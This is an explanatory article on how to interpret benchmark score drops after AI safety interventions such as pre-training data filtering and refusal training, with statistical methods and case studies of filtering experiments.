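# When cleaner training data lowers benchmark scores: what the score gap measures

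## What a benchmark score is and why a safety intervention can lower it

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use the scores to compare models. Developers also make safety interventions, which are changes meant to make a model less harmful, such as removing dangerous or abusive text from its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, or placing filters around it once it is deployed.

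Some benchmark scores fall after a safety intervention. The score gap is the difference in score between a model with the intervention and a comparable model without it. People disagree about whether this gap means the model may have lost a real ability or the benchmark may have rewarded something nobody wants a model to do.

### Training and safety interventions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more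 questions, since the web also contains lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into something more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) post-trained OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They first trained it on example answers that people had written. Then they asked people to rank the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as a reward in more training. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After post-training, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat interface, web access and other software.

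Safety interventions can enter at any of these stages. Before pre-training, a developer can remove whole documents that a word list or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags as unwanted. Token filtering instead keeps the document but stops the model from learning the flagged tokens, so the model can still learn from a page on laboratory practice without learning its one sentence on growing a pathogen. Toxicity filters target insults, slurs and threats, while other filters target dangerous knowledge. In post-training, refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such training at the AI company Anthropic. After deployment, classifiers can check what the user types and what the model writes, and block some of it, without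 changing the model itself.

Filtering the data is slow and expensive compared with adding a classifier at the end, but its main attraction is that its effects may last. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can discard the classifier and train the refusals away, but has to teach the model what it never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for filtering pre-training data among the priorities for downloadable models, which need safeguards that resist removal. Many developers use several safeguards at once, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, so comparing two finished products seldom isolates the effect of any one intervention.

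### How a benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Each problem is an item, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. The items are a sample from a much larger set of possible problems, so interpreting a score always involves guessing how the model would do on the problems left out.

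Marking free text by computer is hard, because two correct answers may have no words in common. Multiple choice avoids the problem, and 40 percent of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it at least in part. The model receives a question with, say, four lettered options and picks a letter. However, guessing also earns points. With four options, a model that guesses at random will score about 25 percent, so its performance should be measured from that baseline rather than from zero. A fall from 45 to 35 percent removes half of the model's score above chance, even though it is less than a quarter of the total score.

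Cloze scoring does without the letters. The evaluator gives the model the question alone, computes the probability that the model assigns to the text of each possible answer, and counts the item as correct if the right answer comes out on top. Long answers suffer under this method, since every further token multiplies in another probability below one, and evaluators correct for length in different ways. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the quantity

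$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. They report that this choice made a significant difference to performance on their own tests.

The scoring method affects how a safety intervention can change a score. Under cloze scoring the model doesn't write anything, so it cannot refuse to answer. Refusals therefore lower scores mainly on benchmarks where the model writes its own reply. But cloze scores depend directly on how probable a piece of text is, so removing a style of writing from the training data makes answers in that style less probable, even if the model's knowledge is unchanged.

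Perplexity is the purest case of this. It has no questions at all and measures how well a model predicts a given text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A model that has never read abusive text will probably have a higher perplexity on it than a model that has, and the developer who filtered the data is unlikely to consider that a defect.

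### The alignment tax

The usual name for what developers give up to make a model safer is the alignment tax, or safety tax. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019. He described a possible tension between having an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and used "alignment tax" for what he would lose by insisting on the first. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) had argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it needs extra code and testing, which is at least close to the same idea, though his argument did not concern benchmarks.

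The term is still used in its broad sense. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to developers' time and computing power as well as lost performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, separated performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. By Leike's definition, there is a performance tax on a capability if the more aligned model performs worse at it than the unaligned model. Leike calls the tax negative if alignment improves performance. Askell and colleagues found a negative tax on coding in their two largest models, whose scores rose when they were given a prompt of example conversations intended to make them more helpful and harmless. The same prompt lowered the coding scores of small models.

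Leike defines the tax as a loss of capability, but it is usually measured as a drop in score on standard benchmarks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also defines the tax as the forgetting of abilities from pre-training, and measures it by lower scores in reading comprehension, translation and common sense. It is easy to overlook that this treats a lower score as a loss of ability. Leike would prefer to state the performance tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs to catch up, so a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. This unit is more practical, but it relies on the same assumption. If the unaligned model got some of its points from faulty questions, the extra computation goes into regaining points that did not reflect ability.

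### Construct validity

Whether a lower score means a lower ability depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it claims to measure. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems in English. A pupil who arrived from Brazil last month fails, and a classmate who found the answer key passes. Both marks are poor evidence of the pupils' arithmetic. Bean and colleagues give an example closer to AI. In mathematics exams that forbid calculators, examiners choose numbers that make the sums easy, so a model's result would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

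Psychologists have worried about this for decades, since they too measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Makers of language-model benchmarks have been less consistent about it. Only 53.4 percent of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and concluded that scores remain useful evidence, but that their meaning depends on construct validity, how evaluators run the test, and contamination (the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data). They are mostly concerned with scores that are too high. The same reasoning applies when a score drops, because the earlier, higher score may have been misleading.

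### Two readings of a drop

One reading of a lower score is that every lost point is performance lost to safety. There are good reasons for this reading. The benchmark usually existed before the intervention, and nobody designed it to make safe models look bad. A developer who discards inconvenient items after seeing the results can explain away any damage. Lost performance also matters commercially. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers would leave for a less aligned rival.

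A lower score may instead mean that the benchmark was rewarding unwanted content, so a cleaner model should score lower. Benchmark authors do not always choose items carefully. In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all the items came from readily available datasets. Some items reward a model for reproducing whatever people wrote on the internet.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, and called this an alignment tax. They also argued that public datasets do not reflect how people use the models. Human raters preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 and 29.8 percent for two versions of GPT-3 that the team had trained on collections of public language tasks. This is decent evidence that such benchmarks don't measure much of what users want, but it is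 not evidence that they reward anything bad. One of the benchmarks on which InstructGPT did worse tested translation from French, which many people want.

Both readings can be true of the same benchmark, because they can apply to different items. Suppose a model scores 70 on a 100-item test before its training data is filtered and 64 after. The filtered model misses nine items that the original got right and gets three right that the original missed. One of the nine asks which part of a cell produces most of its energy, and the model misses it because the filter removed ordinary biology pages along with dangerous ones. Another shows the start of a forum post and asks for the likeliest continuation. The correct answer is an insult, because that is how the real post continued, but the filtered model chooses a civil ending. The first miss is a loss of useful knowledge, while the second is little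 or no loss, though someone building a tool to detect abuse might still want a model that can predict it. The six-point drop counts both misses equally and doesn't show the three gains.

### Five components of a score gap

A score gap can have five components, two of which depend on the intervention's purpose. The target domain is the knowledge or behaviour the intervention is meant to remove, and a nearby domain is legitimate knowledge close to the target, such as ordinary biology when the target is bioweapons knowledge.

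1. Random variation and setup differences. Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, moved scores by much more than their safety prompt did.
2. Intended loss, from losing the target domain. A model that never read about enhancing pathogens fails a question on how to do it.
3. Collateral loss, from losing abilities that people want to keep. The same model fails a school question on how vaccines work.
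4. Withheld answers. The model knows which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, but declines to reply, and the scoring program marks the item wrong.
5. Unearned credit, meaning points for faulty items, undesirable content, answer patterns, leaked questions, guesses or cheating. The unfiltered model had read a web page with the answer key, and the filter happened to remove that page.

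The score gap is only roughly the sum of the five components, because they overlap. Suppose the original model correctly answers ten multiple-choice questions on nerve agents, each with four options. A filter that removes the knowledge leaves the model guessing, so it gets 2.5 questions right on average and loses 7.5 points. Refusal training alone makes the model decline all ten questions and lose 10 points. Using both interventions also loses 10 points, rather than the 17.5 obtained by adding the separate losses, and there is no single correct way to divide those 10 points between intended loss and withheld answers. Some of the boundaries between components are also matters of judgement. One developer may count a question on how a virus enters a cell as part of the target domain and treat the lost point as intended loss, while another may consider it ordinary biology and treat the same point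 as collateral loss.

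## Establishing that the gap is real: paired training runs, random variation and score scales

Dividing a score gap into intended loss, collateral loss and the rest makes sense only if the gap is larger than one that would appear between two models trained the same way. Setup differences and chance can both produce a gap even if the safety intervention has no effect. A developer can remove most setup differences by planning the comparison well, and can measure the random variation that remains.

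### Paired training runs

The cleanest comparison is between two models that one team trains from scratch with the same architecture, size and settings, filtering the data for only one of them. Comparing the filtered model with an earlier release would mix the effect of the filter with every other change the developer has made since. Isolating the effect of a post-training intervention takes less compute, because both models can start from the same base model.

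Both models in a pair should train on the same amount of data. A filter that removes 8 percent of the documents leaves less text to train on, and a model trained on less text tends to do a little worse at everything. This would look like collateral loss, even though deleting as many documents at random would have had the same effect. One remedy is to repeat some of the remaining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once to reach that number. Another is to add new text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair got the same number of examples.

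The text that replaces filtered documents also affects the model. If the filter removes mostly biology and the replacements are recipes and sports reports, the filtered model has also trained on less science, and the comparison measures both changes at once. This comparison is fine for a developer who would train on the recipes, but it can't show whether the dangerous passages themselves were helping the model with ordinary biology. For the last phase of training in one of their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues chose replacements that contained suspicious words but that a classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

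Both models also need the same prompts and scoring code. In a side experiment in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's replies to GSM8K problems. Accuracy on the same replies went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. Even when both models are scored with the same code, a filtered model might lose points because it lays out its answers differently, without being any worse at arithmetic. The null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is a useful check. It compares two samples of output from the same model, so any consistent gap must come from the measurement.

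### Standard errors and pairing by item

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the benchmark's makers had drawn a different set of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, each either right or wrong:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 50 percent on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, each way.

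If models $A$ and $B$ answer different items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. If they answer the same items, it becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across items. The correlation is usually positive, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes. Pairing takes this shared luck out of the calculation. What remains is the disagreement between the models. If the filtered model loses $b$ items and gains $c$,

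$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the earlier example, a model falls from 70 to 64 on a 100-item test, losing nine items and gaining three. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 6.6 points. Pairing the results item by item cuts it to 3.4, but the 95 percent interval still runs from a loss of 12.7 points to a gain of 0.7, so chance alone could explain the drop. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.1 points, leaving little doubt that the drop was more than chance.

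The paired calculation needs results for each item, which developers often don't publish. Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original that had public results for each item. Only one of the two models was right on a median of 12 percent of items, about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right.

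The simple formula can be too optimistic or too pessimistic for two reasons. First, some items are not independent, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Second, models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two middling models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Very small tests are much noisier. Each problem in AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, is worth about 3 points, and *A Sober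 Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated evaluations of the same model on this and similar tests.

### How far scores move between training runs

These formulas treat the two models as fixed, but training is random too. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it reads its documents. Training the same model again with another seed would give a somewhat different score.

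In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models of about a billion weights that differed only in their starting weights, and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Over the last 30 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of one such model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between repeated training runs. A developer who cannot afford a second run can therefore roughly estimate the noise from the last checkpoints of the first.

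Scores vary much more between checkpoints on some benchmarks than on others. Heineman and colleagues measured this variation on a small and a larger model, and the table shows the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely ending to a short description. MMLU covers school and university subjects, and Minerva MATH consists of competition problems.

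| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| Minerva MATH | 25.0% | 4.0% |

Averages over many benchmarks can be much steadier than single scores. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers ran the last tenth of one model's training three times, on different data. The average over ten benchmarks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three runs shared nine tenths of their training, so complete repeats would probably have differed more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight complete runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights differed widely in accuracy, and fixing the order of the data did not remove the differences. Scores also vary with the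 random seed used in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing that seed moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test.

Giving both models in a pair the same seed may cancel some of this random variation, much as giving them the same test items does. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the ordinary model's average varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from the method under test varied by only 0.2. Three seeds are weak evidence, and sharing a seed should work less well when a filter changes much of the training data.

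The most convincing way to show that a gap is real is to repeat the whole comparison. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two methods of cleaning web text by training a small model five times on the output of each. The average scores on its combined benchmark were 0.154 and 0.142, and every run with the higher-scoring method beat every run with the other. It repeated the runs only at its smallest model size because of the cost.

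Repeated training doesn't replace the standard error over items. As Wang points out, every run is tested on the same questions, so the spread between runs cannot show how a different set of questions would have changed the result. The standard error over items doesn't replace repeated training either, because a seed can push many answers in the same direction at once, and the formulas assume that items are independent. Wang compared models that differed only in their seed and found fewer significant differences on HellaSwag than chance alone should produce, but more on a test of factual questions. A single pair of runs with a standard error over items is therefore decent evidence on some benchmarks, but on others it overstates how certain the result is.

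### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to keep their models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They needed an accurate classifier that took little enough compute to run on an entire pre-training dataset. The six methods they tried ranged from matching a list of worrying names, which took the least compute, to prompting Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag documents based on a written description of harmful content. They also fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples, and trained a simple classifier that uses pairs of neighbouring words. Another method compared two language models, one specialised in CBRN text, and flagged a document if the specialised model predicted it much better than the other did.

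No labelled documents existed for testing the classifiers, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Its four-option questions cover topics close to the dangerous ones, because publishing questions on the dangerous topics themselves would help attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged.) Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so the small model scanned the data, either alone, with Sonnet as a second step, or alongside the list of names.

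Each classifier scores documents for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. For each of several thresholds, they pre-trained a pair of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP and everything else with MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions separately, a mathematics test, and perplexity on prose and on computer code. The chemistry and biology questions mattered most because an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage there.

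Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the results worse, and the models filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones used to test the classifiers. That could explain why the filter had no effect, but it doesn't easily explain why the score rose. Random variation between training runs seems a simpler explanation for the rise, and if so, it may also account for some of the differences in the other results.

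The team chose to use the small model on its own. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7±0.4 to 30.8±0.4 percent, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. The comparison is well designed, but there are two reasons for some caution. If the team picked 0.939 after seeing the results, the figures probably overstate the filter's effect a little, and a fresh pair of runs at that threshold would be a fairer test. The team also used WMDP questions to help choose the classifier, so the filter may be better at removing the knowledge WMDP tests than other weapons knowledge.

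### One drop on three scales

The drop from 33.7 to 30.8 is 2.9 percentage points. It is also 9 percent of the original accuracy, since $2.9/33.7 = 0.086$. Chen and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 33 percent, and this is correct as well. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed 2.9 of those. Their chance-corrected score is

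$$R = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - c}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - c} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.67$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The relative loss is $1 - R$, or 33 percent.

This is the most sensible of the three scales for comparing benchmarks, but it doesn't show how little the model knew to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the model trained on unfiltered data knew about 11.6 percent of the answers and the one trained on filtered data knew 7.7 percent, about a third less. The same 2.9-point drop from an accuracy of 80 percent would be a relative loss of only 5 percent on this scale.

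Dividing by a small number also magnifies the error. Chen and colleagues don't explain what ±0.4 stands for. If it is a standard error $\sigma$, and the errors of the two scores are independent, the standard error of the relative loss is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - c}\sqrt{1 + R^2} = \frac{0.4}{8.7}\sqrt{1 + 0.67^2} = 0.055$$

or 5.5 percentage points, which puts the 95 percent interval at roughly 22 to 44 percent. If ±0.4 is already a 95 percent interval, the standard error is about half as large.

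However, ±0.4 looks too small to be the ordinary standard error over items. *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions in its published version, so the standard error at 33.7 percent accuracy would be 0.78 points, and any subset would give a larger one. Perhaps ±0.4 is the spread between repeated runs. Using 0.78 instead, and without pairing, the drop is still 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the filter probably did reduce this knowledge. The relative loss would then be 33 percent, give or take 21, so its size is rather uncertain.

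Chen and colleagues put perplexity on a similar-looking scale by subtracting the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity from 2, so that 1 again means no change. But scores of 0.98 for code and 0.98 for MMLU don't represent equal losses, because a 2 percent rise in perplexity is not a 2 percent loss of knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses training compute as a common unit instead.

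### What "no significant drop" rules out

The mathematics results in Anthropic's experiment went up at some thresholds and down at others. Real damage should generally grow as the filter gets stricter, so this pattern looks like noise, and mathematics is among the noisiest things to measure in small models. The noise would have made harm hard to detect, so it isn't evidence that the filter was harmless. One remedy is to measure the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, which changes more smoothly than the number of right answers. Heineman and colleagues found that this raised the signal-to-noise ratio on Minerva MATH from 1.9 to 88.6. As with cloze scoring, though, a change of style alone can affect the result.

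"No significant drop" means only that any drop was too small to distinguish from chance in that test, and an insensitive enough test will never detect one. Chen and colleagues are careful about this in their results, but their summary makes a stronger claim when it describes the approach as "preserving its beneficial capabilities".

Readers can judge such a claim if they know the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true drop that the test would probably have found. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an observed drop must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count. A true drop of exactly that size would fall short about half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. Finding it 80 percent of the time takes another 0.84 standard errors:

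$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE$$

Suppose a developer tests for collateral loss with 500 four-option biology questions, and the filtered and unfiltered models disagree on 14 percent of them. This is the median rate Singh observed for compressed models on MMLU, and two separately trained models would probably disagree more. The standard error is then about 1.7 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 4.7 points. If the unfiltered model scores 45 percent, it is 20 points above chance, so the filter could remove nearly a quarter of the model's measurable biology knowledge and the test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the loss.

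After the results are in, the developer can also calculate the largest plausible drop by adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed drop, which gives a one-sided 95 percent limit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for its null results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports both the bound and the minimum detectable effect, with the caveat that a bound calculated from the data only excludes larger effects. The bound doesn't establish that the two models are equivalent, because nobody decided beforehand how large a difference would matter.

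It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, but testing against that limit takes many items. If two models disagree on 14 percent of items and there is no true difference between them, a developer needs 2,164 items for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a drop of more than 2 points, and four times as many to rule out a drop of more than 1 point. The figure of 2,164 comes from Singh, who gives it for ruling out a change in either direction, though the usual calculation for that gives about 3,000. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and the acceptable loss had not been stated in advance for any of them. A developer who has filtered a dataset could do better by reporting how large a loss the test could not rule out. If the biology score in the example fell by 1 point, the developer could report that the drop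 was not significant, but that the test could not rule out a loss of up to 3.8 points, or 19 percent of the model's score above chance.

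## Filtering dangerous knowledge: the intended loss and the damage nearby

A filter for dangerous knowledge is meant to lower scores in the target domain, so the relative loss of a third that Chen and colleagues measured on WMDP was a success. A lower score in a nearby domain, such as school biology, is unintended damage.

An overall score combines the intended loss of dangerous knowledge with the damage to nearby subjects. Suppose a 100-item test has 20 questions on dangerous virology, 30 on ordinary biology and 50 on history and law, each with four options. A model trained on unfiltered data gets 12, 18 and 30 of them right, for a score of 60. With a well-aimed filter, the results are 5, 17 and 30, and with a badly aimed one they are 9, 13 and 30. Both filtered models score 52. But the well-aimed filter reduced the model to guessing on dangerous virology and lowered its ordinary biology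 score by one point. The badly aimed filter left more than half of the dangerous knowledge in place and lowered the biology score by five points. Splitting the test by subject is enough to distinguish these filters, provided that people agree on which subject each question belongs to.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for the training data of their 6.9-billion-weight models, targeting the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions. A large language model first read thousands of biology papers on the target topics and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms stayed in the dataset. The team then fine-tuned a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to classify the rest. Looking up words takes very little compute, so the whole process added less than 1 percent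 to the training compute.

The strong filter removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific and instructional text. A milder filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept the caught documents that the classifier approved, so it removed 4.96 percent.

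Much of what the word list caught was probably harmless. For another model, the team removed a document only if the classifier scored it at least 0.5 for being on the target topic, which removed just 0.94 percent of the documents in the main phase. If the classifier was about right, roughly nine out of ten documents that the strong filter removed in that phase were off target.

To look for collateral loss, O'Brien and colleagues scored two subsets of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. One contains only high-school and college biology, which the team wanted the model to keep. The other leaves out those two subjects, virology, and medical genetics, so it measures knowledge far from the target. Virology and medical genetics are in neither subset because they overlap with the topics in WMDP. The team also used Lambada, HellaSwag, and PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The table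 gives accuracy in percent and includes MMLU as a whole.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Lambada | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The intended loss is large. Under cloze scoring, the strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing. On multiple choice, it removed 42 percent of the score above chance, and some of the remaining points may come from patterns in the answer options rather than knowledge. The milder filter removed 50 percent, but the two filters differ by only 1.4 points on 868 questions, which is well within chance. The filter fits this test unusually well because the team drew the word list from a collection that includes the papers behind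 the WMDP questions, so the effect on other dangerous knowledge may be smaller.

The milder filter raised the average of the four general tests by 1.8 points, but nearly all of this came from a seven-point rise on Lambada. Lambada tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, so the replacement documents or chance seem more likely explanations for the rise than the removal of biology. Under the strong filter, MMLU fell by 1.7 points, or 9 percent of the score above chance. Another model whose final phase used the word list alone lost 1.8 points, while the two models whose final phase used the classifier lost 0.1 and 1.0. These results suggest that the word list alone does some damage and that the classifier prevents part of it, but there are too few training runs to be conclusive.

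O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net damage outside biology. The overall MMLU score is a poor guide to damage within biology. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 20-point fall in both high-school and college biology would lower the total by only 0.7 points. However, biology can hardly explain the whole 1.7-point fall under the strong filter. The four subjects the team set apart would have to lose an average of 24 points each, but a model at this level typically scores less than that above chance. Some of the loss probably lies in the other 53 subjects, which still include anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medical subjects, all fairly close to the target. Filtering by a list of pathogen terms could easily remove pages that teach medicine.

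Still, the unintended loss was small for a filter that removed one document in twelve. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, which would explain the small loss fairly well. A model can learn what a cell membrane does from thousands of other pages, but the details of a particular influenza experiment may appear in only a handful of papers, and the filter removes most of them.

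### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, so discarding a page also removes any useful biology on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether filtering only the unwanted tokens would do less damage to the nearby domain.

Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the target domain and biology as the nearby domain. A successful filter would let a model learn how cells divide but not how to treat a tumour. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, and measured how well each predicted text from papers in medicine, biology, and other fields.

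Classifying tokens is harder than classifying documents, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full dataset.

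They filtered the flagged tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read a medical token as context for later words but never trains it to predict that token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of each, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million weights on the filtered data. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology. One would expect this if medical and biological facts often appear in the same document.

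The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions. When the models wrote their own answers to health questions, one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering lowered multiple-choice scores slightly in biology and had no effect on them in less related subjects. However, the filters that removed the most tokens worsened predictions in every domain.

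### Converting a loss into training compute

Rathi and Radford measured prediction by the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, which means that a rise of 0.2 in the loss on medical papers and the same rise on biology papers need not represent equal damage. They therefore converted losses into training compute, in four steps:

1. Train several models of increasing size on unfiltered data. For each, record the training compute $C$ and the loss $L$ on medical papers.
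2. Plot both on logarithmic scales and join the points. They lie roughly on a straight line, which means that $L \approx aC^{-b}$ for some constants $a$ and $b$.
3. Train a model on filtered data with compute $C_f$ and measure its loss $L_f$ on the same papers.
4. Read off the compute $C^*$ with which an unfiltered model would reach the loss $L_f$.

The slowdown is then

$$\frac{C_f}{C^*} \approx \left(\frac{L_f}{L_0}\right)^{1/b}$$

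where $L_0$ is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the full compute $C_f$. A slowdown of 1 means that the filter did no damage, so the ideal filter has a slowdown of 1 in biology and a very large one in medicine.

For the models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown in medicine was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Larger models in this experiment also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with about the square of model size. This implies that a model of 1.8 billion weights predicted medical papers about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 22 million weights after token removal, or 330 million after document filtering.

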